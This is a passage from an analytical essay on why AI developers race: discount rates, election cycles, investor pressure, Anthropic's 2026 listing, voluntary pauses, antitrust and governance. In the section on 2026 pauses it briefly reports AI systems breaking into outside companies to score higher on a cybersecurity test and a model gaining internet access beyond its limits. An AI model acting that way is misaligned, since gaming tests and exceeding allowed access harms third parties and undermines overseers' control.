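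This calculation leaves out discounting, which would make cheating more attractive because the punishment comes after the decision to cheat. But a penalty 12 months away loses only 3 percent of its value at a discount rate of 3 percent a year, compared with 28 percent at a rate of 33 percent. At an ordinary discount rate, the shrinking time limit is a much bigger problem than discounting.

### A developer far ahead

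Impatience matters most when no rival is close. Tan notes that a leader who can verify that its competitor is far from launching no longer has to fear being second, and can consider whether a launch is worth its risks. In Gan's model, the contest term disappears when there is only one lab, leaving only the discount rate in the hurdle. A single lab runs a 6 percent risk of catastrophe if it discounts at 3 percent a year, 12 percent if it discounts at 9 percent, and 33 percent if it discounts at 33 percent.

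A developer that stops can stay ahead for longer than the length of its lead. In Gan's scenario for the two countries, the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower loses that source and takes 12 months to close a six-month lead. That is close to the 1.3-year wait Bostrom recommends in several of his scenarios. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, though, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

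Whether the leader should use that time also depends on what its rival will do afterwards. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader can keep pace with safety until its rival catches up. The leader gains by waiting if the rival will then slow down too. If the rival will keep racing, waiting gives up the lead for only a brief period of safety, and the leader does slightly better by racing at once, with a payoff of 0.3448 rather than 0.3396.

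## Elections and terms of office

In Gan's model, the risk falls most when one rule binds every lab. Governments could impose such a rule, but the politicians in charge may leave office before it has any visible benefits.

### How an election changes the discount rate

Leaders face a hazard rate of losing office, much as everyone faces a hazard rate of death. If S(t) is the chance that a leader is still in office after t years, a result at that date gets the weight

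w(t) = e^(−ρt) × [S(t) + k(1 − S(t))]

Here k measures how much the leader cares about results after leaving office. It is 0 for someone who cares only about their own time in power, and 1 for someone who cares equally about what happens afterwards.

Suppose a president is four years from an election, has an even chance of winning it, and must leave after eight years in any case. Spread evenly over the four years, an even chance of defeat is a hazard of about 17 percent a year. Adding a discount rate of 3 percent gives about 20 percent. But almost all the danger falls on one day, so the spread-out figure misstates how the president would weigh particular dates:

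| Years from now | Citizen, ρ = 3% | President with k = 0 | Same hazard spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 97% | 82% |
| 3 | 91% | 91% | 54% |
| 5 | 86% | 43% | 36% |
| 10 | 74% | 0% | 13% |

Until the election, the president is as patient as the citizen. Suppose fast AI development would bring a benefit worth 10 in year three, while a safety programme would bring one worth 20 in year six. Both people value the first benefit at 9.1 today, but the citizen values the second at 16.7 and prefers safety, while the president values it at 8.4 and prefers speed. The president would choose safety if the chance of re-election were above 55 percent, or if k were above about 0.1, so even slight concern for a party, a reputation or the country can outweigh the effect of the election in this example.

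Terms of office distort decisions most when the danger is five or ten years away. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one third. A president who believed that would expect any catastrophe to come before the next election, and so would have no electoral reason to discount it.

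There is some direct evidence that longer terms change behaviour. Ernesto Dal Bó and Martín Rossi studied Argentine legislators whose terms had been set by lottery, and found that those with longer terms worked harder, by measures such as attendance and the number of bills they introduced. They argued that effort takes time to bring rewards. The study did not measure concern for the distant future.

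### Political business cycles

William Nordhaus's *The Political Business Cycle* (1975) is the classic account of electoral impatience. In his model, voters judge a government by unemployment and inflation, and give the most weight to recent conditions. Stimulating the economy lowers unemployment quickly but raises inflation only later, so the government stimulates before an election and tightens policy afterwards. Over the whole cycle, voters get more inflation than they would have chosen.

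Nordhaus looked for this pattern in nine countries between 1947 and 1972. He found it clearly in Germany, New Zealand and the United States, but saw little sign of it in Australia, Canada, Japan or Britain. Alberto Alesina and Nouriel Roubini (1992) tested the theory on 18 rich countries over about three decades. They generally rejected its predictions about output and unemployment, though inflation tended to rise after elections.

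Governments have more control over their budgets than over the whole economy, so later researchers looked for election effects in budgets. Adi Brender and Allan Drazen (2005) found that deficits grew in election years in a sample of 68 democracies, but new democracies accounted for the result. The effect disappeared in established democracies, perhaps because voters and journalists there had learned to spot election-year deficits.

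Kenneth Rogoff proposed a subtler version in 1990. Voters in his model aren't fooled, but they can see some kinds of spending sooner than others. A capable government proves its competence before an election by shifting money from investments that mature later to spending that voters notice sooner. For AI, this seems a more plausible worry than a general boom, because voters can see a new data center more easily than a better test for deceptive behaviour in a model.

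### Votes for relief but not for preparation

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra tested whether voters reward prevention. They combined presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 American counties with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They asked whether the president's party did better in a county when that county received more money for disaster relief or for disaster preparation.

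Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. Federal spending showed the same preference, with roughly $3 billion a year going to relief and about $200 million to preparedness.

Voters' gratitude for disaster relief can last beyond one election. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller found that the German government's response to the 2002 Elbe flood raised its vote share in the affected areas by about 7 percentage points in that year's election. A quarter of the gain remained in 2005, but it had disappeared by 2009.

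The voters Healy and Malhotra studied may have been doubtful about prevention rather than impatient. People can see a relief cheque but not a flood that was prevented, and they may doubt that money for prevention was well spent. Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews found support for this in a survey experiment, where people were reluctant to back policies with delayed benefits largely because they doubted the benefits would arrive. If doubt is the problem, the remedy would be better evidence that a safety measure works, rather than appeals to care more about the future.

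The result probably applies to AI in one respect, because a government that prevents an AI catastrophe will struggle to prove that it did. This helps explain why Shulman and Thornley found governments underspending on prevention. But voters can oppose a technology without being able to judge any particular safeguard, and many opposed AI in 2026.

### Whether elections push governments to race

Terms of office may lead politicians to favor AI development over safety work because the benefits of development arrive sooner. On the day after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced at the White House that they intended to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years, the length of a presidential term. Construction jobs and rising share prices also arrive within the term, while the benefits of safety work, such as avoiding a disaster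 in 2032, would come under a successor.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the speed about right, and 8 percent thought it too slow. About 80 percent said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. In a separate survey of voters, half said AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*).

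So a politician who wanted only to please voters would have had little reason to promise a faster race. Trump opposed slowing down anyway, citing China, a reason that fits rivalry better than electoral pressure. In the same poll, 67 percent disapproved of his handling of AI. The Constitution bars him from running again, so re-election can't be his motive, though he could still want results before he leaves office in January 2029.

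Campaign money can also make elections favour faster AI development. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that can spend without limit on campaigns), began with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others, and set out to discourage AI regulation. But it reported no new donations in the last quarter before the midterms, and by then groups favouring AI safety had become a major source of campaign money (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

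### The 2026 midterms

Before the vote, public worry had produced little legislation. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills that month. Trump went further than Congress. He dismissed safety warnings as a "hoax" early in September, but on September 29, five weeks before the election, he signed an accord on model safety with AI executives (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Electoral pressure might explain the change, but so might that month's disclosures that AI agents had broken into outside systems during testing.

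Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale. Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. Because the question combined AI with data centers, it would count voters angry about power bills together with voters afraid of extinction. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that 40 of 41 jurisdictions voted against unchecked data center development in local ballot measures.

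Most of these complaints concern harms that people already feel or expect soon. Voters who want lower bills may slow AI by blocking data centers, but a company that built its own power plant could satisfy them and still train its next model just as fast. So the short horizon that might make voters neglect a distant catastrophe can also make them favour restraint, though not necessarily the kind that reduces the risk of catastrophe.

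Irwin and colleagues expect voters in 2028 to judge whether politicians managed to do anything about AI, and think new policies will have to affect people's daily lives. That gives Democrats two years to show results. That deadline favours disclosure rules, limits on chatbots for children and public hearings over slower work such as training government inspectors.

### When the AI bills would take effect

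Even so, proposals in Congress became much stronger. In June, a bipartisan draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, as described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By early December there were three major bills on frontier AI, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

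- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organizations and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies and let regulators limit how fast capabilities grow.

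Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so all three would have to start again in the new Congress, which convenes in January 2027. The next table shows when their main provisions would apply if they became law on either of two hypothetical dates. The FRONTIER dates come from the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan has since revised.

| Provision | Delay | Law signed April 2027 | Law signed October 2027 |
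|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI: emergency orders to halt a model | almost none | April 2027 | October 2027 |
| FRONTIER, July text: rules for companies' safety plans | up to 180 days | September 2027 | March 2028 |
| FRONTIER, July text: published plans and outside audits | up to 1 year | April 2028 | October 2028 |
| SAFE AI: most other measures | 18 months | October 2028 | April 2029 |

The next US presidential election is on November 7, 2028. The SAFE AI Act would have to become law by early May 2027 for most of its measures to apply before then. If it became law after July 20, 2027, those measures would begin under the next president. Hashim and colleagues give no start date for MONITOR, which Schiff introduced on December 3.

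An 18-month delay would let sponsors claim credit before the election while companies bore most of the costs after it. But the electoral calendar may not have determined the date. A new regulator needs time to hire staff and write rules, and the emergency powers, which could upset companies most, would start first. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly.

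Legislation might also fail to pass. With 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override a veto if every member voted.

States may act sooner. In November, a report commissioned by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended powers to cap AI's automation of its own development and to order emergency shutdowns. Newsom was about to leave office, so finishing what he started would fall to his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, who promised to work on the recommendations from January. But Newsom may run for president, so his time horizon may extend well beyond his term as governor.

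The American record in 2026 gives little support to the claim that voters force politicians to race, though it covers only one country over a few months. Researchers have not yet tested whether governments relax AI rules, approve more data centers or cut safety budgets as elections approach. American states would be a good place to test this, since they hold elections for governor in different years and some governors can't run again.

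### Leaders without competitive elections

If elections shorten horizons, rulers who don't face them might plan further ahead. The economist Mancur Olson made the best-known argument for this in 1993. He reasoned that a bandit passing through a village takes everything, but one who settles down and expects to rule for decades leaves people enough to invest, because a richer village pays more tax later. Olson, Christopher Clague, Philip Keefer and Stephen Knack later found that autocrats who had held power longer tended to protect property and contracts better. This is only a correlation, which may arise because rulers who govern well last longer.

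Olson's argument depends on secure tenure. A ruler who expects 20 more years in power faces a hazard rate of about 5 percent a year, well below the 17 percent in the earlier example. A ruler with a one-in-three chance of losing power each year faces a continuous hazard rate of about 40 percent. The political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and found that insiders had removed more than two-thirds of them in coups. Authoritarian leaders who lose power this way risk prison or death, so they have more reason to put staying in power first than a president facing electoral defeat.

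Succession makes the problem worse. A ruler who names an heir creates a rival with supporters, but if the ruler names nobody, officials can't be sure that any long-term plan will survive. Age also limits how long even the most secure ruler can stay in power.

China's leaders plan over long periods. The State Council's 2017 plan for AI set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. It called for China to have an initial set of AI laws and a capacity to assess AI safety by 2025, and to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Xi Jinping has led the country since 2012 and removed the presidency's two-term limit in 2018, but he has no clear successor.

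Lower-level officials in China have much shorter horizons. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found that provincial leaders were more likely to be promoted when their economies grew faster, which rewards quick results. Gang Guo found that county spending rose fastest in leaders' third and fourth years in office, when a promotion decision was likely to be near. This looks very much like the political business cycle seen in democracies, although these leaders are seeking promotion rather than votes. A mayor who hopes for promotion might subsidize AI companies for the same reason that an American governor welcomes a data center.

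China's record on AI safety is mixed. It issued binding rules for public generative AI services in 2023, within months of publishing a draft. The State Council also put a general AI law on its legislative agenda that year, but no such law followed. On November 3, 2026, the national planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the news site ifeng. That month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

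These statements show that Chinese institutions take the danger seriously enough to discuss it in public, but not that China will slow down. A long horizon could favour either slowing down or pressing on, because in the models of rivalry a patient government values both survival and permanent leadership more than an impatient one does. Nobody has compared AI safety spending across countries by how long their leaders expect to stay in power, and such a comparison would prove little because so few countries are at the frontier.

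### Tying politicians' hands

Politicians who know that they or their successors will be tempted by short-term gains can give a decision to someone else. Independent central banks are the usual model. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no sign of slower growth. Adam Posen objected that strong opposition to inflation, especially from banks, produces both low inflation and an independent central bank. Independence may therefore work best where it already has powerful supporters.

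An AI regulator's job would also be harder to define than a central bank's, because nobody can measure the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe the way they can check whether inflation is above 2 percent. The American bills would give their regulators little independence. All three place the new body in the Commerce Department, and under FRONTIER's July text the commerce secretary would appoint its head. A new president could change its direction on taking office.

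Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 requires governments to set limits on emissions about 12 years ahead, beyond the next two elections, and an independent committee reports on progress. Britain met its first three limits, which ran to 2022, though the 2008 recession and the decline of coal made that easier. Bodies that speak for future generations have been less durable. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for them in 2001 and let the post lapse five years later.

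Treaties can bind later governments, but often don't. Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies and concluded that most treaties outside trade and finance had failed to produce their intended effects. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed likely to help. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and it has ended almost all production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Paris climate agreement has no comparable penalty, and the United States left it under Donald Trump, rejoined under Joe Biden and left again after Trump returned to office.

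An AI treaty would need penalties that outlast a change of government and inspections that get faster over time, as in Gan's model of a pause between two countries. No such treaty exists yet, so the evidence from policy on money, climate and ozone can only suggest which designs are worth trying. Emergency powers would be easier to test, because a government can use them within a single term, but whoever holds them must still be willing to stop a popular or profitable model.

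## Investors and the finances of AI companies

An AI company that holds back a model loses money in two ways. Its income arrives later, and rivals may permanently take some of that income. Investors' impatience explains only the first loss. If that loss is much smaller than the second, most of the financial pressure to hurry comes from rivalry.

### The cost of time and the cost of position

Investors expect a company to earn at least what they could get elsewhere at similar risk. This return is the cost of capital, and it serves as the company's discount rate. At 12 percent a year, a company whose future profits all arrive t years late loses this fraction of its value:

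1 − 1.12^(−t)

At a discount rate of 12 percent a year, delaying a model by six weeks costs a company 1.3 percent of the present value of its future income, and delaying it by six months costs 5.5 percent. Both figures are upper limits, because the company keeps selling its current model in the meantime. Most of the 12 percent compensates investors for risk. At a risk-free real interest rate of 2.5 percent, a six-week delay would cost only 0.3 percent.

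If a rival permanently takes a fraction x of the company's business during the delay, the company loses a fraction x of its value. For a six-week delay, this loss is larger than the loss from the delay itself once x is above 1.3 percent. The table converts this threshold into points of market share for a company with 30 percent of the market.

| | Six-week delay | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Value lost to time | 1.3% | 5.5% |
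| Share a rival must take for good to cost more | 0.4 points | 1.7 points |
| Share a rival must take for two years to cost more | 1.9 points | 8.2 points |

The last row is based on level profits, with about a fifth of a company's value coming from the first two years. For a fast-growing company, those years account for a smaller share, so a rival would have to take more.

These are small shares of a market in which customers can easily switch. Even for an investor who demanded a 30 percent annual return, a six-week delay would reduce the company's value by only 3 percent. The company would lose as much if a rival permanently took 0.9 percentage points of the market. So a company considering a delay of a few weeks has more reason to fear its competitors than its investors' impatience. The two costs are closer for a six-month delay if the lost customers would come back.

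The loss of position falls on the company, but not necessarily on its shareholders. An investor with equal stakes in all the leading developers loses nothing when customers move between them, as long as total profits stay the same. If every developer paused for six months, the investor's stakes would lose 5.5 percent of their value. If those stakes were 5 percent of the investor's wealth, the loss would be less than 0.3 percent of that wealth. A selfish investor should accept that loss to cut the chance of a fatal catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points.

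### Growth that the share price already assumes

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026, at $83 each. It raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) compares with the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June. On November 30 the shares closed at $106.45, which valued the company at $1.42 trillion, according to 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*. (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, gives more than $2 trillion at $111.50, which implies a larger count of shares.)

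*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document Anthropic filed before selling shares, reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. Investors valued the company at $1.42 trillion, about 21 times a year's revenue at that pace. To earn 12 percent a year without dividends, they would need the company to be worth $2.5 trillion in five years. If it then had a 30 percent profit margin and sold for 25 times its profits, its annual revenue would have to be about $335 billion, five times the present pace.

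That requires growth of 38 percent a year. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter alone, which Mowshowitz calls disappointing. He blames a period when its models compared less well with those of OpenAI and other companies, so investors seem to notice when a company falls behind.

Fast growth also makes a short delay look much worse in quarterly accounts than it is. If revenue is growing by 45 percent a quarter and all of it arrives six weeks late, sales at any given date are 16 percent lower for as long as that growth lasts. The same delay costs the company 1.3 percent of its value over its life, so the loss looks twelve times as large to executives who worry about next quarter's sales.

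### Contracts, debt and ageing chips

Anthropic has committed to pay roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. That is more than 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The total includes at least $276.2 billion for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, says Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time.

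Long contracts mostly raise the cost of losing competitive position, because the fixed payments continue when customers leave. The payments themselves are not a cost of delay, since they are due whether or not a company delays. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11 percent in the third quarter, so if revenue fell by 5 percent and costs stayed the same, nearly half of that profit would disappear.

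Anthropic is in no immediate danger of running out of cash. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year from the end of September. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion before the listing, and Zinner reports that the listing and a private sale raised about $117 billion more. Together, these sums would cover the year's commitments about three and a half times. Anthropic will come under financial pressure later if its revenue doesn't grow as fast as its bills.

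Some financing depends directly on speed. The chipmaker AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic installed AMD chips and reached set milestones. AMD paid half of that at the listing, so Anthropic no longer has to reach the early milestones to get that money.

Chips also lose value quickly, which gives companies a reason to keep them busy but a rather weak reason to train the next model sooner. In 2025 Amazon cut the working life it assumes for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. A chip that lasts five years loses about 2.3 percent of its purchase price in six weeks. The owner wastes that money only if the chip sits idle, and a company that delays training a model can use its chips to serve customers or do safety research. Companies that haven't bought chips yet can gain by waiting, because next year's chips will do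 more for the same price.

### Investors and employees who want to sell

A venture capital fund usually has about ten years to return its investors' money. A fund that bought into Anthropic in 2021 would want to sell by about 2031, and may have pressed for growth until it could sell. It can now sell on the stock market to investors with longer horizons, at a price that reflects expected profits after 2031.

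Employees with shares have a nearer date in mind, the end of the lock-up, which usually stops insiders from selling for some months after a listing. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, expects insider sales and the end of lock-ups to test the share price. Staff benefit if good news arrives by the time they can sell. Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen (2017) found a similar effect among chief executives. Companies slowed the growth of their investment, including research, in quarters when the chief executive was about to gain full ownership of a large block of shares.

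Staff equity has not made everyone at Anthropic favour developing AI quickly. Before the listing, many employees and some senior leaders signed a letter calling for greater coordination on the pace of AI, as the company acknowledged in a post quoted by Fortune (2026).

### Whether stock markets make managers short-sighted

In 1989 the economist Jeremy Stein showed how managers might sacrifice future profits even when investors are rational and nobody is fooled. Suppose a company can add $100 million to this year's profit in a way that costs it $120 million next year. Investors can't see it do this, and they treat high profits as a sign of lasting strength, so the extra $100 million raises the share price. A manager who cares about today's price therefore goes ahead.

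Investors expect companies to raise their reported profit at the expense of future profit, so they subtract $100 million from what every company reports. They subtract the same amount from a company that doesn't do this, which makes it look weaker than it is. Every company therefore keeps doing it, although they would all be better off if they all stopped.

An AI company could do the same by cutting safety tests short to release a model before the end of a quarter. But the trap depends on secrecy. If a company announces and explains a delay, investors needn't mistake the lower sales for a weaker business. Stein's model therefore predicts more trouble from hidden shortcuts than from public pauses.

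Executives say they would behave somewhat as Stein described. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for a paper published in 2005. About 80 percent would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet a profit target, and 55 percent would delay a new project even if that meant a small loss of value. The survey asked executives what they would do and didn't measure how much value companies actually lose.

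Those answers count against the claim that short-sighted investors cause an AI race. The executives would meet their targets by spending less on research and starting projects later. An AI company that did this evenly across its work would slow down. But safety research would probably be cut more than other work, because safety research brings in less revenue.

Companies also seem to behave differently once they list on a stock exchange. John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist found that listed American companies invested less than similar private ones and responded less to new opportunities. Shai Bernstein compared companies that listed with others that filed to list but withdrew. After listing, companies produced less important inventions of their own, judged by how often later patents cited them, and lost some of their best inventors.

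Yet stock market investors have also funded companies through years of losses. Amazon listed in 1997 and made its first annual profit in 2003. Tesla listed in 2010 and did so in 2020. The economist Steven Kaplan has argued that if American companies had been neglecting the future since critics first complained of it, their profits should eventually have suffered, but that this has not happened. The price of Anthropic's shares also depends on profits that investors expect many years from now.

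Patient investors can still favour speed because, like patient rivals in models of the race, they have more to lose than impatient ones from falling behind permanently.

### What interest rates imply about investors' expectations

If investors expected AI to transform the world soon, bond prices should show it. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made this argument in January 2023. People who expect to be vastly richer in 15 years have little reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have none. Either way, borrowers would have to offer more to attract savings, so real interest rates (those left after inflation) should rise. With an extinction hazard h added to the Ramsey equation, the real rate is

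i = δ + γg + h

With γ = 1, certain growth of 30 percent a year would push the real rate above 30 percent. Investors are rarely certain, and a small probability has a much smaller effect. Suppose there is a probability q that AI brings either extinction or enormous wealth before a bond repays its holder in T years. In both cases the repayment is worth almost nothing to the holder, so the bond's annual yield must rise by about

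−ln(1 − q)/T

| Chance of either outcome before repayment | Extra yield, 10-year bond | Extra yield, 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

When Chow and colleagues wrote, the American government was paying about 1.5 percent above inflation on 30-year bonds. They concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years, and that anyone who did could profit by betting that rates would rise. They later supported this reasoning with evidence from many countries that real rates were higher when forecasters expected faster growth.

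By the end of 2025, the 30-year real yield was about 2.5 percent. If the whole rise were due to AI, it would imply about a 25 percent chance that one of the two outcomes arrives within 30 years. Ten-year yields had risen by only about half a percentage point, which would imply about a 5 percent chance within ten years. Government deficits or central banks' bond sales could explain much of the rise. Heavy borrowing to build data centers also raises rates, even if lenders expect only a profitable industry. In November 2026 investors were worrying about another cause of higher yields, a possible rate increase by the Federal Reserve, which 정 lists among the reasons American shares fell that month.

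In 2025, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. They found that long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. This suggests that investors lowered their expectations for growth, or thought both existential catastrophe and a post-scarcity economy less likely, though the number of releases was small.

Other objections concern the theory. A trader who correctly predicts extinction can't collect winnings afterwards, and gains only by borrowing and spending beforehand. Few investors can afford to hold a losing bet for 20 years waiting for everyone else to agree. Explosive growth might also make a few owners rich and leave most workers without wages. Workers who expected that would save more, which would lower interest rates. So low rates are evidence that most investors don't expect a transformation soon, but not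 strong evidence about whether one is coming.

If investors came to require a higher return, they might slow the race to build advanced AI. Raising the required return from 12 to 15 percent increases the cost of a six-week delay only from 1.3 to 1.6 percent. But it cuts the value of ten years of level income from a data center by 11 percent, and some data centers would no longer be worth building.

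### The delays and pauses of 2026

Several companies slowed down voluntarily in 2026. In July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a security breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An AI system had broken into outside companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. On August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

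At a 12 percent cost of capital, a two-week pause costs a company at most 0.4 percent of its value. OpenAI was also responding to incidents that could have cost it far more. These pauses show that a company can stop despite investors' expectations, but they give little evidence of how long it would stop without an emergency.

Anthropic's delay is a better test because no incident prompted it. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of training. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects that include alignment (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

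*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He thus measured the setback against the company's lead over rivals. That fits the arithmetic, though a chief executive's own account is again weak evidence.

Despite the delay, Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16 percent that day, adding about $190 billion to its value. A 1.3 percent loss would have been about $16 billion. But the shares had already risen by 11 percent on the previous trading day, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) notes, and other technology shares rose as well. 정 adds that some buyers were looking for a bargain after the price had fallen below $83 the week before. An effect of 1 or 2 percent could not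 be seen among movements of this size, so the rise rules out only a large loss of confidence.

The delay may also have been too small to matter much to anyone. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Six weeks of delay would have so little effect partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, as does work at other companies. The estimate doesn't include what the extra safety work might achieve, which could be more important. Lifland and colleagues think that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

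A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs, which outsiders can't easily determine. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune after earlier slowdowns that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of occasional decisions by individual companies.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. If such a wait delayed all of Anthropic's profits, 14 days would cost 0.4 percent of its value and 90 days 2.8 percent. Investors' impatience is unlikely to explain why Anthropic stopped at 14 days, since the longer wait would still cost so little. The risk of losing its position to rivals is a more likely reason, because Amodei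 supports a longer wait under a law that would bind them too.

Critics found the voluntary wait almost worthless. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that reaching a decisive level of capability might take six more generations of models, in which case six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks.

### The lawsuit over talk of slowing down

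If companies slowed down together, as under the common rule in Gan's model, they would lose time but not their competitive position. But competition law discourages such agreements. American law forbids competitors to agree to limit output, and anyone harmed can sue for three times their losses.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

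The subscribers will have to prove that the companies made an agreement. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that competitors don't break the law merely by behaving alike, so several companies can legally slow down if each decides to on its own. Public statements make the case harder to judge, because companies can use them to signal what they will do if others follow. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to say less about pausing, even though rivals need to hear a promise to pause before they can trust it.

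In November the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' answers in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies would learn from guidance what the government is likely to prosecute, but they could still face private lawsuits. A law requiring every company to wait would protect them much better, because they would be following a public rule instead of a private agreement.

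### How Anthropic limits shareholders' power

Most listed companies answer to a board that shareholders elect. Anthropic divides votes and profits among five classes of shares, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out:

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the public and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote | yes |
| N | mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | almost none | yes |
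| F | a company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | none |
| T | the Long-Term Benefit Trust | elects a majority of the board | none |
| E | employees other than the co-founders | limited matters only | none |

Shareholders elect three of the seven directors in the general vote, so the founders can choose those three if they act together. The Trust elects the other four. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose, which is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

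These rules strongly protect a decision to delay from the usual threats, because shareholders can't vote out the board and a hostile bidder can't buy control. That weakens the pressure in Stein's model, where managers act out of concern for today's share price.

The share price still matters. A fall would make it harder for Anthropic to pay its staff partly in shares, as it does now, and to raise the money it will probably need to meet its commitments. Suppliers also have rights under their contracts that their shares don't give them. Zinner notes that these cover when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Votes would be little protection against a creditor that Anthropic couldn't pay, though Zinner found no sign that suppliers had used their contractual rights to apply pressure.

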